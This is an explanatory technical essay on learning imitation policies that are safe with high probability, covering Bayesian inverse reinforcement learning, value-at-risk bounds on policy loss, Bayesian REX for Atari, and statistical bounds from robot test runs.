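# Learning an imitation policy that is safe with high probability

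## What it means to learn a safe policy from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a driving system, learns a task from recordings of a demonstrator doing it. The demonstrator is usually a person but sometimes another program. This approach is useful because a nurse, for example, can show a robot what to do without writing code or defining a numerical measure of good performance. The agent must use the recordings to learn a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, including situations that no recording contains.

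Researchers mostly judge imitation policies by their average performance, which is not enough for some tasks. *Probabilistically Safe and Correct Imitation Learning*, a project page from Good Systems at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the example of self-driving cars. People want these cars to act safely with high confidence, which good average performance does not guarantee. Brown's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), gives the example of a hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed, a skill it picked up by imitating a demonstrator. A hospital would want to know, before putting it to work, how far its lifting might fall short of what the demonstrator intended. But the robot has to infer that intent from the demonstrator's actions alone.

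### Policies, returns and feature counts

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. For a mobile robot, the state might include its position and its distance to nearby obstacles, and the actions might be the torques on its wheels. The reward function R gives each state a numerical score based on what the demonstrator wants. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones.

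The return of a policy π under a reward function R is the discounted sum of rewards that the policy collects on average:

V(π, R) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Much of the literature also assumes that the reward is linear in a set of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as whether the floor is wet. The return of a policy π is then V(π, R) = w·Φ(π), where Φ(π) lists the policy's feature counts, which are the expected discounted number of times the policy encounters each feature.

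Suppose γ is 0.9. A policy that stands on wet floor forever has a wet-floor count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A policy that crosses one wet tile three steps after the start has a count of 0.9³, or about 0.73. If wet floor has a weight of −0.5, it lowers the first policy's score by 5 and the second's by about 0.36. The counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so a computer can calculate them once and then score the policy under thousands of candidate rewards with almost no further computation. A reward that is linear in the features can still be a complicated function of the state, because the features themselves can be complicated functions of the state, such as the outputs of a neural network.

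To say how badly a policy does, one compares it with the best policy available. The policy loss is the return of the best policy under R minus the return of the policy in question:

L(π, R) = max over π′ of V(π′, R) − V(π, R)

A loss of zero means that no policy does better under that reward. Multiplying all the reward weights by ten multiplies the loss by ten without changing which behaviour is best, so Brown fixes the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to one.

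### Copying behaviour or inferring its purpose

The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, which treats the recordings as a supervised learning problem, with states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the right answers. This takes little computation, but errors compound. A small mistake takes the agent into a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to follow and makes a larger mistake. The DAgger algorithm reduces this problem by asking the demonstrator for more labelled actions during training. Brown objects that the whole approach captures how the demonstrator acted but not why. An agent that only copies has no estimate of what the demonstrator wanted, so it cannot measure its own loss.

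Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to supply the missing estimate. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high return under a given reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the inverse problem of finding a reward function that explains observed optimal behaviour. The agent can then optimise its own policy for the inferred reward.

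Usually, infinitely many rewards are consistent with the demonstrations. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three sources of this ambiguity. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the one the agent observed. Rescaling a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. And two substantively different rewards may both make the observed behaviour optimal in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Fixing the scale of the weights removes only the rescaling problem, and Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that infinitely many rewards can remain.

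More data of the same sort will not identify the reward either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward stays undetermined even when the observer knows the optimal behaviour perfectly. They show that if an agent's objective includes a bonus for randomness in its actions, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Recordings of a nurse in one ward provide neither kind of variation.

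Not knowing the true reward sometimes matters less for safety than it may seem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application, in which case nobody needs to know which one is true. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm that exploits this. Its policy performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, although the algorithm may never find that reward. This is possible because, by the formula for the return, two policies with the same feature counts have the same return whatever the weights are. An agent can therefore match the demonstrator's counts without knowing the weights, but it will do no better than the demonstrator.

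Ambiguity is a problem when the agent faces a choice on which the rewards that fit the demonstrations disagree. Brown describes a person who places a vase in the centre of a table once. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a certain cup. In the demonstration, the same spot satisfies all three goals, but if the cup is moved, the first and third require different spots.

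### The reward posterior

Since the demonstrations leave many rewards standing, an agent can keep all of them and weigh them by plausibility. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), do this with Bayes' rule. The agent begins with a prior distribution P(R) over reward functions and updates it on the demonstrations D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

The result is the reward posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions after the agent has seen the demonstrations. To compute it the agent needs P(D | R), the probability that a demonstrator with reward R would have acted as this one did. The common choice is a softmax model:

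P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally under R from then on, and the sum is over all actions b available in s. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of this expression over every recorded state-action pair. The rationality parameter β is the assumed strength of the demonstrator's preference for better actions. If there are two actions and one is worth 1 more than the other, the model demonstrator picks the better one half of the time with β = 0, about 73% of the time with β = 1, and more than 99% of the time with β = 5.

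Suppose two candidate rewards start out equally probable, with β = 1. Under the first, the action that the demonstrator took is worth 1 more than its only alternative. Under the second, the two actions are worth the same. The first reward has a probability of 59% after one observation and 98% after ten such observations. If both rewards instead give the demonstrated action the same advantage, each observation multiplies both likelihoods by the same number, so the ratio between the rewards' probabilities stays at its prior value no matter how many observations there are. The Bayesian method represents the remaining ambiguity as a spread of probability, and part of that spread comes from the prior alone.

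In practice, the posterior is represented by a long list of sampled rewards. The standard technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo, proposes new weights step by step and keeps or rejects each proposal according to its probability. Each proposal requires solving the decision process again to get the values Q, so the method is slow for large problems.

### Two tasks that are easy to confuse

Brown's dissertation begins from a task that he calls high-confidence policy evaluation. Someone supplies a policy π, from whatever source, together with the demonstrations D and a confidence level 1−δ. The algorithm must return a number B that probably exceeds the policy's loss under the demonstrator's true reward R∗:

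Pr[ L(π, R∗) ≤ B(π, D) ] ≥ 1 − δ

Brown uses δ for the confidence level in his equation and for the permitted chance of failure in his later formulas. He then computes a bound on the value at risk of the loss, which is a chosen quantile of the loss across the reward posterior.

Learning a safe policy is a different task. Now someone supplies the demonstrations, a tolerable loss ε and the permitted chance of failure δ, and the algorithm must return the policy, π̂(D):

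Pr[ L(π̂(D), R∗) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Learning takes the loss limit as input and returns a policy, the reverse of evaluation. Evaluation always has a correct answer, even if it is a useless one, but learning may have none. Suppose the demonstrations leave two rewards equally probable, and the agent gets a single turn. One gives a reward of 10 for turning left and the other gives 10 for turning right. An evaluator can correctly report a bound of 10 for any policy. But no policy satisfies a learner with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, because turning either way loses 10 with probability one half, and tossing a coin loses 5 on average under either reward. To keep its guarantee, a learning algorithm must therefore be able to return no policy or get more data.

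Brown says that his bounds solve only the evaluation task. Early in the dissertation, he defines a safe algorithm as one that provides a measure of confidence in the correctness of its output. This definition is modest, because a robot that reports that its loss may be enormous satisfies it, even though the report does not help its patient. In the abstract, he concedes that the bounds leave open how an agent should "learn a policy that is safe with high probability". At the end of his sixth chapter, he names two matters he has not yet dealt with in detail: what an agent should do once it finds that it probably performs badly, and how it should optimise for good performance with high confidence in the first place.

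His last two research chapters each offer an approach. One, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, takes the reward posterior as fixed and searches for a policy that balances average return against return in the worst part of the distribution. The other lets the agent ask the demonstrator for more help in the states where its policy runs the highest risk.

Brown did not think either one settled the question. The dissertation's sixth chapter scales the bounds up to tasks with visual input, such as Atari games, and his future work for that chapter includes using high-confidence performance bounds "to perform safe policy optimization". He had already tried optimising a bound on one small navigation task, using a simple hill-climbing search that changed the policy one state at a time to lower the value at risk of its loss. He also leaves to future work whether robust optimisation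 of the policy loss would give different results from the two objectives in Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning. His method that queries the demonstrator comes closest to learning a policy that is safe with high probability. It takes a threshold ε, keeps asking until the value at risk of the policy's loss is below ε in every state it considers, and then returns the policy, but it needs a demonstrator who keeps answering. Brown's methods for a fixed set of demonstrations can search for a more cautious policy, but none takes a tolerable loss as input and guarantees a policy that stays within it.

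### What the probability ranges over

Both formal statements use the symbol Pr without specifying what is random. At least three interpretations are possible, and they give different kinds of guarantees.

The probability can be taken over the reward posterior, with the demonstrations and the policy held fixed. The guarantee is then that the policy's loss is at most ε under rewards that together hold at least 1−δ of the posterior probability. This describes the agent's beliefs after seeing these particular demonstrations, so it is only as reliable as the prior, the features and the softmax model behind it. Brown acknowledges that the uncertainty in his methods concerns the agent's internal beliefs, and that policies robust in this sense may not match a human's intuition about safe behaviour.

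Or it can range over the draw of the training data. Here the true reward is fixed, though unknown, and the demonstrations are a random sample of what the demonstrator might have done. The guarantee now belongs to the learning procedure: if many agents each received their own sample and ran the same algorithm, at most a share δ of them would end up with a loss above ε. Brown restates a theorem of this type by Syed and Schapire (2007). For an algorithm that matches feature counts, with k features, the return comes within ε of the demonstrator's with probability at least 1−δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

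m ≥ 2 / (ε(1−γ)/3)² · ln(2k/δ)

This guarantee applies to learning and needs no prior over rewards, but it requires many demonstrations. With eight features that each lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, on a scale where no return exceeds 10, the formula requires about 10,400. Brown calls bounds of this kind too loose to be useful in practice.

A guarantee over the posterior and a guarantee over the data agree in one special case, when the demonstrator's reward is drawn from the agent's prior and the demonstrator acts as the softmax model assumes. An algorithm that keeps its posterior probability of failure below δ on every data set will then also fail in less than a fraction δ of repetitions. Without those assumptions, it may fail far more often. For example, if the prior gives the demonstrator's reward very low probability, the agent may learn an unsafe policy nearly every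 time while being 95% confident that the policy is safe.

The third candidate is the runs of the policy. Even with the reward and the policy fixed, runs differ because the environment and the policy's own choices are random. The floor may be slippery one day, or the patient may move. The return V is an average over such runs, so a bound on policy loss does not limit how often a single run ends badly. A policy with a loss of zero may still drop one patient in a hundred, if no other policy does better on average. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, call the risk from random transitions aleatoric and the risk from not knowing the reward epistemic, and they see no obvious way to adapt methods built for the first to the second.

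Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a detour or by a shortcut. The detour returns −4 under every reward in the posterior. The shortcut crosses ground that appears in none of the demonstrations. It returns −2 under rewards that together hold 96% of the posterior, and −42 under the remaining 4%. The mean return is −4 for the detour and −3.6 for the shortcut, so an agent that maximises its average return over the posterior takes the shortcut. The 4% is the probability that the demonstrator strongly minds that ground, not the fraction of trips that go badly. If the demonstrator does mind it as much as the pessimistic rewards imply, the shortcut returns −42 on every trip, and no good trips offset the loss.

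## How the performance of a given policy is bounded

An agent that does not know the demonstrator's reward can still score a policy under the rewards that remain plausible and check how bad the scores get. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, AAAI 2018) turns this idea into an algorithm. The agent may have learned the policy from the same demonstrations that the algorithm uses to evaluate it.

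### From sampled rewards to a bound

The algorithm takes the decision process without its reward function, the policy π, the demonstrations D, a value for the rationality parameter, and two numbers called α and δ. It then does four things:

1. Sample N reward functions R₁, …, R_N from the reward posterior.
2. Compute the policy loss under each one, Zᵢ = L(π, Rᵢ).
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest, Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … ≤ Y_N.
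4. Return Y_k as the bound, where

k = ⌈ Nα + z·√(Nα(1−α)) − ½ ⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and z is the value that a standard normal variable is below with probability 1−δ. For δ = 0.05, z is about 1.645.

The second step takes little extra computation. The sampler already has to solve the decision process for each proposed reward, which gives the best possible return under that reward. The policy's own return follows from its feature counts.

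The α-VaR of the loss is the value that the loss stays at or below with posterior probability α. With 100 samples and α = 0.95, the 95th loss in the sorted list can be too low an estimate, because a sample can easily contain a smaller share of bad rewards than the posterior does. Among N samples, the number of losses below the true VaR follows a binomial distribution with mean Nα and variance Nα(1−α). The formula for k therefore adds z standard deviations to the mean, which leaves a chance of only about δ that Y_k is below the VaR.

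In his dissertation, Brown replaces the normal approximation with the exact binomial distribution. The index he prints is one too low by his own derivation. With 100 samples, α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, it is k = 98, which has a confidence of 88% under his probability formula. Using k = 99 raises the confidence to 96%, and the normal approximation also gives k = 99.

α and δ are easy to confuse because both are often set to leave a 5% allowance. The level α sets how much of the posterior over the demonstrator's reward the bound has to cover, while δ accounts only for the error from approximating that posterior with a finite number of samples. Drawing more samples can make that error negligible, but a share 1−α of the posterior stays outside the bound however many are drawn. A "95% confidence bound on the 0.95-VaR" can therefore be safely read as giving only 90% confidence, not 95%, that the true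 loss is below the bound, because the two 5% allowances can add up. Even the 90% holds only if the posterior is right.

The binomial calculation also assumes independent samples, which Markov chain Monte Carlo does not produce. Each proposal is a small step from the current weights, so neighbouring samples are similar. In the grid-world experiments, Brown and Niekum ran their chain for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th sample to weaken the correlation. This leaves 495 samples, for which the formula gives k = 494 at α = 0.99, so the bound is the second-largest loss. Its value depends heavily on whether the chain visited the few rewards under which the policy does worst. If the samples were independent, 299 would be enough for the largest loss to exceed the 0.99-VaR with 95% confidence. Correlated samples carry less information, and the formula for k does not correct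 for any remaining correlation. A chain that never reaches some region of plausible rewards can return a bound that is too low, with no sign of the error in the output.

Brown and Niekum found that the likelihood was sensitive to demonstrations in which some state-action pairs appear much more often than others, so they removed the duplicates. A nurse who takes the same action in the same state ten times then counts as having taken it once. Because repetition no longer strengthens the evidence, the posterior is usually more spread out than it would be under the softmax model alone.

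### The shortcut at two sample sizes

In the earlier example, the detour returns −4 under every reward, while the shortcut returns −2 under 96% of the posterior and −42 under the other 4%. If these are the only two policies, the shortcut's loss is 0 under the 96%, because the detour returns less. Under the other 4%, its loss is −4 − (−42) = 38.

If α = 0.95, δ = 0.05, and 100 samples fall in exact proportion to the posterior, the sorted list has 96 zeros followed by four entries of 38. The formula gives 95 + 3.58 − 0.5, which rounds up to k = 99, so the bound is 38. With 2,000 samples in the same proportion, the list has 1,920 zeros followed by 80 entries of 38. The formula then gives k = 1,916, so the bound is 0.

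The arithmetic is correct. The true 0.95-VaR of the shortcut's loss is 0, because the bad rewards hold less than 5% of the posterior and VaR does not depend on the size of losses beyond its quantile. It would still be 0 if the loss on those rewards were 38 million instead of 38. With 100 samples, the bound was high only because its margin for sampling error reached into the tail. More samples shrink this margin, and at about 1,200 it no longer reaches the tail, so the bound misses the danger.

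The detour loses 2 under the 96% of rewards for which the shortcut is better, so its bound is 2 at either sample size. Someone who compared the routes by their bounds would therefore prefer the detour with 100 samples and the shortcut with 2,000.

With 2,000 samples, raising α to 0.99 restores the bound of 38 for the shortcut, but the bound would still miss a catastrophe with a probability of 0.5%. Brown and Niekum say that other risk measures, including conditional value at risk, could replace VaR in their method. The conditional value at risk for the shortcut at α = 0.95 is 30.4, because four fifths of the worst 5% of cases have a loss of 38 and the rest have none.

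### A worst case from feature counts alone

Brown and Niekum needed something to compare their bound with, and they derived a simple one that uses no posterior. Assume that the demonstrator acts optimally and that the absolute values of the reward weights sum to one. The loss of a policy π is then w·(Φ(demonstrator) − Φ(π)), the weighted difference between the two lists of feature counts. The worst possible reward for π puts all its weight on the single feature where the counts differ most. Hence

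L(π, R∗) ≤ maxᵢ | Φᵢ(demonstrator) − Φᵢ(π) |

In the wet-floor example from the previous section, if the demonstrator crosses one wet tile after three steps (a count of 0.73) and the policy stands on wet floor forever (a count of 10), the bound is at least 9.27. With that example's weight of −0.5, the wet floor accounts for a loss of only about 4.6. The bound is larger because it must hold for a demonstrator who cares only about wet floors, even if the recordings make such a person very unlikely.

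This worst-case feature-count bound is slightly tighter than an earlier one by Abbeel and Ng, who measured the difference between the counts by its Euclidean length. It uses no prior or probability distribution over rewards. But the demonstrator's exact counts are unknown, so in practice one estimates them by averaging over the recorded trajectories, and an accurate estimate may need many complete trajectories. The VaR method can use fragments of a demonstration, or even single state-action pairs, because it compares the policy with the best policy under each sampled reward rather than with the demonstrator's trajectory.

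### Grid worlds and a highway

The main test used 200 random grid worlds of 9×9 cells. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, and the agent was not told the reward for each type. It could move in four directions, but each move went in the chosen direction 70% of the time and otherwise slipped to one side. The discount factor was 0.9, and the agent could start in any of nine cells. For each world, Brown and Niekum drew random reward weights, computed the optimal policy, and recorded demonstrations of 100 steps from it. The agent then found the most probable reward and adopted the optimal policy for it. The algorithms had to bound this policy's loss.

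The authors measured how often each bound was at least as large as the true loss and how far it exceeded that loss on average. The feature-count bound never fell below the true loss. The VaR bounds rarely did, and they were much tighter after only a few demonstrations. In another experiment, they made an optimal policy choose a wrong action in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, the feature-count bound overshot the true loss by four times as much as the loosest VaR bound did. After nine demonstrations, the VaR bounds still held in more than 95% of worlds, even for a policy that was wrong in over three quarters of its states.

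Brown and Niekum stress most the comparison with Syed and Schapire's older guarantee for algorithms that match feature counts. That guarantee is a Hoeffding-style bound, which follows from a general inequality about averages of bounded quantities. They applied both bounds to policies from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The 0.95-VaR bound was on average 0.94 above the true loss with one demonstration and 0.13 above it with nine, and it held in 98% of the worlds. The Hoeffding-style bound was on average 142.59 above the true loss with one demonstration and 47.53 above it with nine, and it needs 23,146 demonstrations to match the VaR bound with one.

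Those exact figures are doubtful. With eight features, a discount factor of 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the inequality printed in the paper gives a bound of about 102 for one demonstration and about 11,800 demonstrations to match. The conclusion holds either way. In these grid worlds the rewards of two cells differ by at most 1, so no policy can lose more than 10 in total. Both 47.53 and 102 exceed that limit, so neither bound is informative.

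The Hoeffding-style bound holds for any demonstrator reward that is linear in the features, but the VaR bound depends on the posterior. The grid-world experiments closely matched the assumptions behind that posterior. Brown and Niekum drew the true weights uniformly, as the agent's prior assumed, and the demonstrator acted optimally, very nearly as the agent's model predicted. In this special case, a guarantee over the posterior must also hold over repeated trials. The 0.95-VaR bound's 98% accuracy is good evidence that the sampler and the index k work correctly, but weak evidence that the bound would hold for a human demonstrator whose goals were not drawn from the prior. In a further test, the bound often failed when the rationality parameter was too high for a noisy demonstrator.

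The driving task was closer to realistic use because its purpose was to choose among existing policies. A car moves faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and can change lanes or leave the road. Brown and Niekum recorded a single 100-step demonstration in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. They used it to bound the loss of three policies. One avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, one stays on the road but ignores other cars, and one stays on the road and tries to hit them.

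| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | 0.95-VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, prefers right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the careful policy last. The demonstrator used all three lanes and the careful policy mostly uses one, so their lane counts differ greatly, while collisions are too infrequent to produce an equally large difference. The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly because it also uses the demonstrator's choices. A demonstrator who repeatedly steers around cars probably wants to avoid hitting them, and the rewards that explain this behaviour have most of the posterior probability. The result is an average over 20 repetitions of one simple simulation with no true reward to check against, so it supports the ranking but not the size of the bounds.

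### Scaling to Atari with preferences

The grid worlds are small enough for a computer to solve thousands of times, but for an Atari game played from screen images, evaluating the likelihood of one proposed reward would mean training a new game-playing agent, which takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem with Bayesian REX (short for reward extrapolation), which uses a different kind of evidence. It needs a set of demonstrations and a list of judgements about which of two is better.

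The likelihood of one such judgement, that demonstration j is better than demonstration i, is

P(j is better than i | R) = exp(β·R(τⱼ)) / ( exp(β·R(τᵢ)) + exp(β·R(τⱼ)) )

Here R(τ) is the total reward that R assigns to the recorded trajectory τ, and β now stands for confidence in the judgements. The formula has the same form as the softmax model of the demonstrator, but it contains no optimal values Q. A computer can evaluate it by adding up rewards along existing recordings, without solving or running the game.

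Brown and colleagues make this faster still by first training a neural network to compress each game screen into 64 features. They train it to match the rankings and to do several tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next screen or the action that led from one screen to another. They then freeze the network and sample only the weights on the 64 features. Since the reward is linear in these features, each demonstration reduces to 64 sums, one per feature. With 66 judgements, one for every pair among 12 demonstrations, an ordinary laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

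Bayesian REX's posterior covers only the final-layer weights. If the frozen features leave out something the demonstrator cares about, no sampled reward can include it, and the spread of the samples does not reflect the omission. In small grid worlds, where both methods can run, the older Bayesian method was clearly better when the agent had more than five optimal demonstrations, while Bayesian REX did better when the demonstrations were flawed but ranked.

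Bayesian REX gives a lower bound on the policy's return instead of bounding its loss, because computing the loss requires the return of the best policy under every sampled reward, which would take too much computation here. It computes the policy's return under each sampled reward, sorts the returns and takes the 5% quantile. It omits the earlier algorithm's correction for sampling error, which would be tiny if the 200,000 samples in these experiments were independent.

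The method learned from 12 mediocre but correctly ranked demonstrations and did not use the game score. Agents trained on the average sampled reward beat the best demonstration in all five games tested. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out layers of bricks, the best demonstration scored 32 and the agent averaged 391. The gain in Seaquest was modest, from 600 to 735.

The test results for the bounds are more mixed. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the lower bounds correctly ranked four policies of increasing skill. A fifth policy in the test did nothing, so the game ran until the emulator stopped it after 99,994 steps. The learned reward tends to give a little for every step survived, so doing nothing scored very well on average.

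| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 5% quantile | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best of the four | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, best of the four | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, trained on most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout, never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the useless policy scores well on the mean but poorly on the quantile. In Breakout, however, the policy that plays by far the best has the lowest bound, far below that of a policy that never starts the game. Brown and colleagues suggest that this happened because no demonstration reached the top layers of bricks, so the rankings could not rule out that the demonstrator wanted to hit only the lower ones. Caution about the best player was therefore reasonable given the demonstrations. When they added a recording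 of the strong player, ranked above the original demonstrations, and one of the idle policy, ranked below them, the strong player's bound rose from −370.2 to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5.

These bounds are in units of a learned reward, not game score, and they have no fixed meaning outside the posterior that produced them, as the change of 659 after two extra rankings suggests. In Enduro, a racing game, the bound was −113.2 for a human who played well and −214.3 for one who rammed other cars. This order is correct, which may be enough for choosing between policies. But a user who wants to check a policy against a tolerable loss ε needs a scale to judge whether −113.2 is acceptable, and Bayesian REX does not provide one.

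### Counting successes in test runs

If someone can tell a good run from a bad one by watching it, we can evaluate a fixed policy more directly by running it on the robot and counting the successes. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) measures a policy by its true success rate p over a distribution of starting conditions. Although p is unknown, the number of successes in n independent runs follows a binomial distribution, so we can compute a lower bound on p that holds with probability 1−δ.

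The calculation that fixed the index k also works for robot runs in place of sampled rewards. If a policy fails 1% of the time, the chance of 299 successes in a row is just under 5%, so 299 clean runs show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. At the same confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9% after 20 clean runs and 5.8% after 50. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, uses a two-sided interval instead, which puts the lower limit on the success rate at 83.2% after 20 successes in 20 trials. Drawing 299 samples from a posterior may take seconds on a laptop, but a person has to reset the scene for each of 299 robot trials.

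In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) computed lower bounds on the success rates of policies learned by copying. They tested a robot that had been trained, with nothing else on the table, to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With other objects present, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, which gives a lower bound of 64.1% at 95% confidence. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the bound was 3.5%. In simulation, a change of colours badly hurt two of five policies and barely affected the other three, and the researchers saw no clear reason for the difference.

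Most tests since then have been of a similar size or smaller. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual number of trials in robot manipulation at 10 to 60. In a typical recent result, from *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), a robot seated a gear correctly in 25 of 30 runs, an observed rate of 83.3% with a 95% interval from 66.4% to 92.7%. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), it takes about 100 real runs to estimate a single success rate to within ten percentage points. Comparing policies is harder, and *Physical AI* calculates that telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy.

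Simulation can replace some of these runs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run the policy in many simulated scenes and repeat a small number of them on the real robot. They then estimate the real average score as

(average simulated score) + (average of real minus simulated score on the paired scenes)

The second term corrects the simulator's bias, so the interval is valid even if the simulator is poor. One test measured how well a policy handled other objects after it had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the width of the 90% interval for its average score fell from 0.187 to 0.16.

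For this policy, the method needed over 25% fewer hardware trials than testing on the real robot alone. It needed over 20% fewer for a larger general-purpose policy whose simulated scores correlated moderately with the real ones. In another test, the simulated scores had almost no correlation with the real ones, and the simulations brought no benefit.

All these intervals depend on how people run the tests. Vincent and colleagues ask experimenters to fix the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions in advance, because stopping once enough runs have gone well invalidates the bound. Trials that share a setup or an operator may also be correlated. The bound applies only to the conditions that the runs sampled, so *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) estimates a separate success rate, from 100 simulated episodes, for each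 of seven execution speeds between half and three times normal speed.

The definition of success also needs checking. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 5 of 200 scenes register a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot has done anything meaningful, so a policy that never moves would score 2.5%. This is the same problem as with the idle Beam Rider player, except that here people wrote the scoring rule by hand.

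The probability in these bounds comes from the randomness of the test runs. The policy and its success rate are fixed, and if many teams repeated the test, at most a share δ of them would compute a lower bound above the true rate. Some researchers prefer a Bayesian version. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) starts from a uniform prior over p and reports the posterior after the runs. For 20 successes in 20 runs, this gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 13.3%, close to the non-Bayesian bound of 13.9%. Unlike Brown and Niekum's posterior, which describes uncertainty about what counts as success, this one describes uncertainty about how often the robot succeeds.

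If engineers send the robot along the shortcut 50 times and it reaches the goal every time, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails to reach the goal on fewer than 5.8% of trips. These results don't change the 4% probability that the demonstrator strongly minds the ground the robot crossed, since nobody doubted that the robot would arrive. If the demonstrator scores the trips instead, a single trip may be enough to show whether they strongly mind, because every trip along the shortcut goes badly under the pessimistic rewards.

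## Why a bound on one policy does not produce a safe policy

An engineer who can bound the loss of any policy may still fail to find a safe one by trying policies until a bound is low enough. Every available policy may have a bound that is too high, and searching systematically for a better policy is computationally hard. A bound that is valid for a policy picked in advance can also be wrong for a policy chosen by a search.

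### When every available policy fails

In the highway test, the careful driver had the lowest VaR bound, 0.85. Someone who tolerates a loss of 1 can pick that policy. Someone who tolerates only 0.5 has to reject all three policies, and the bounds are little help in deciding what to do next.

The same high bound can have two causes. The policy may do badly under most plausible rewards, like the car that tries to hit other cars, in which case a different policy would do better. Or the plausible rewards may conflict, as they do for the agent that earns 10 either for turning left or for turning right, in which case no policy has a low loss. Brown and Niekum suggest that a robot whose bound is too high could ask for more demonstrations. This helps if the new demonstrations settle the conflict, but it does little for a fixed bad policy, whose loss stays high however well the agent knows the reward.

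The bound is one entry in a sorted list of losses, so the engineer can find the sampled reward that produced it and check which feature causes the loss. Suppose the bound is the 99th of 100 losses, equals 6, and comes from a reward that penalises wet floor. She reroutes the robot around the wet floor and closer to the beds. If three other rewards now give losses of 8, the bound rises to 8. To find out whether any policy would pass, she has to minimise the bound over all policies.

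### Percentile optimisation

Operations researchers had studied this problem before it came up in imitation learning. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, treat it for decision processes whose rewards or transition probabilities are uncertain. With uncertain rewards, the task is to

maximise y over all policies π and numbers y, subject to Pr[ V(π, R) ≥ y ] ≥ α

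The best y is the highest return that any policy reaches with posterior probability α, or the highest achievable VaR. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) explains that the solution provides both a policy and a high-confidence lower bound on its return. The same optimization applies to the learning task if we replace V with −L and set α = 1−δ. Some policy then keeps its loss within ε with posterior probability 1−δ exactly when the best y is at least −ε.

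Planning for a known reward is much easier. The return w·Φ(π) is linear in the feature counts, and choosing between two policies by a coin toss at the start gives feature counts halfway between theirs. The problem is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. Maximising the average return over the posterior is just as easy, because it is the same as planning for a single reward with the average weights.

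VaR lacks this structure. Suppose there are two shortcuts, one over gravel and one over grass. The gravel route returns −42 under 4% of the posterior and −2 under the rest. The grass route returns −42 under a different 4% and −1 under the rest. At α = 0.95 their VaRs are −2 and −1, because VaR ignores the worst 5%. An agent that chooses between them by a fair coin toss averages −21.5 under the first 4% and −22 under the second. These two cases make up 8% of the posterior, more than the 5% that VaR ignores, so the VaR of the coin toss is −21.5.

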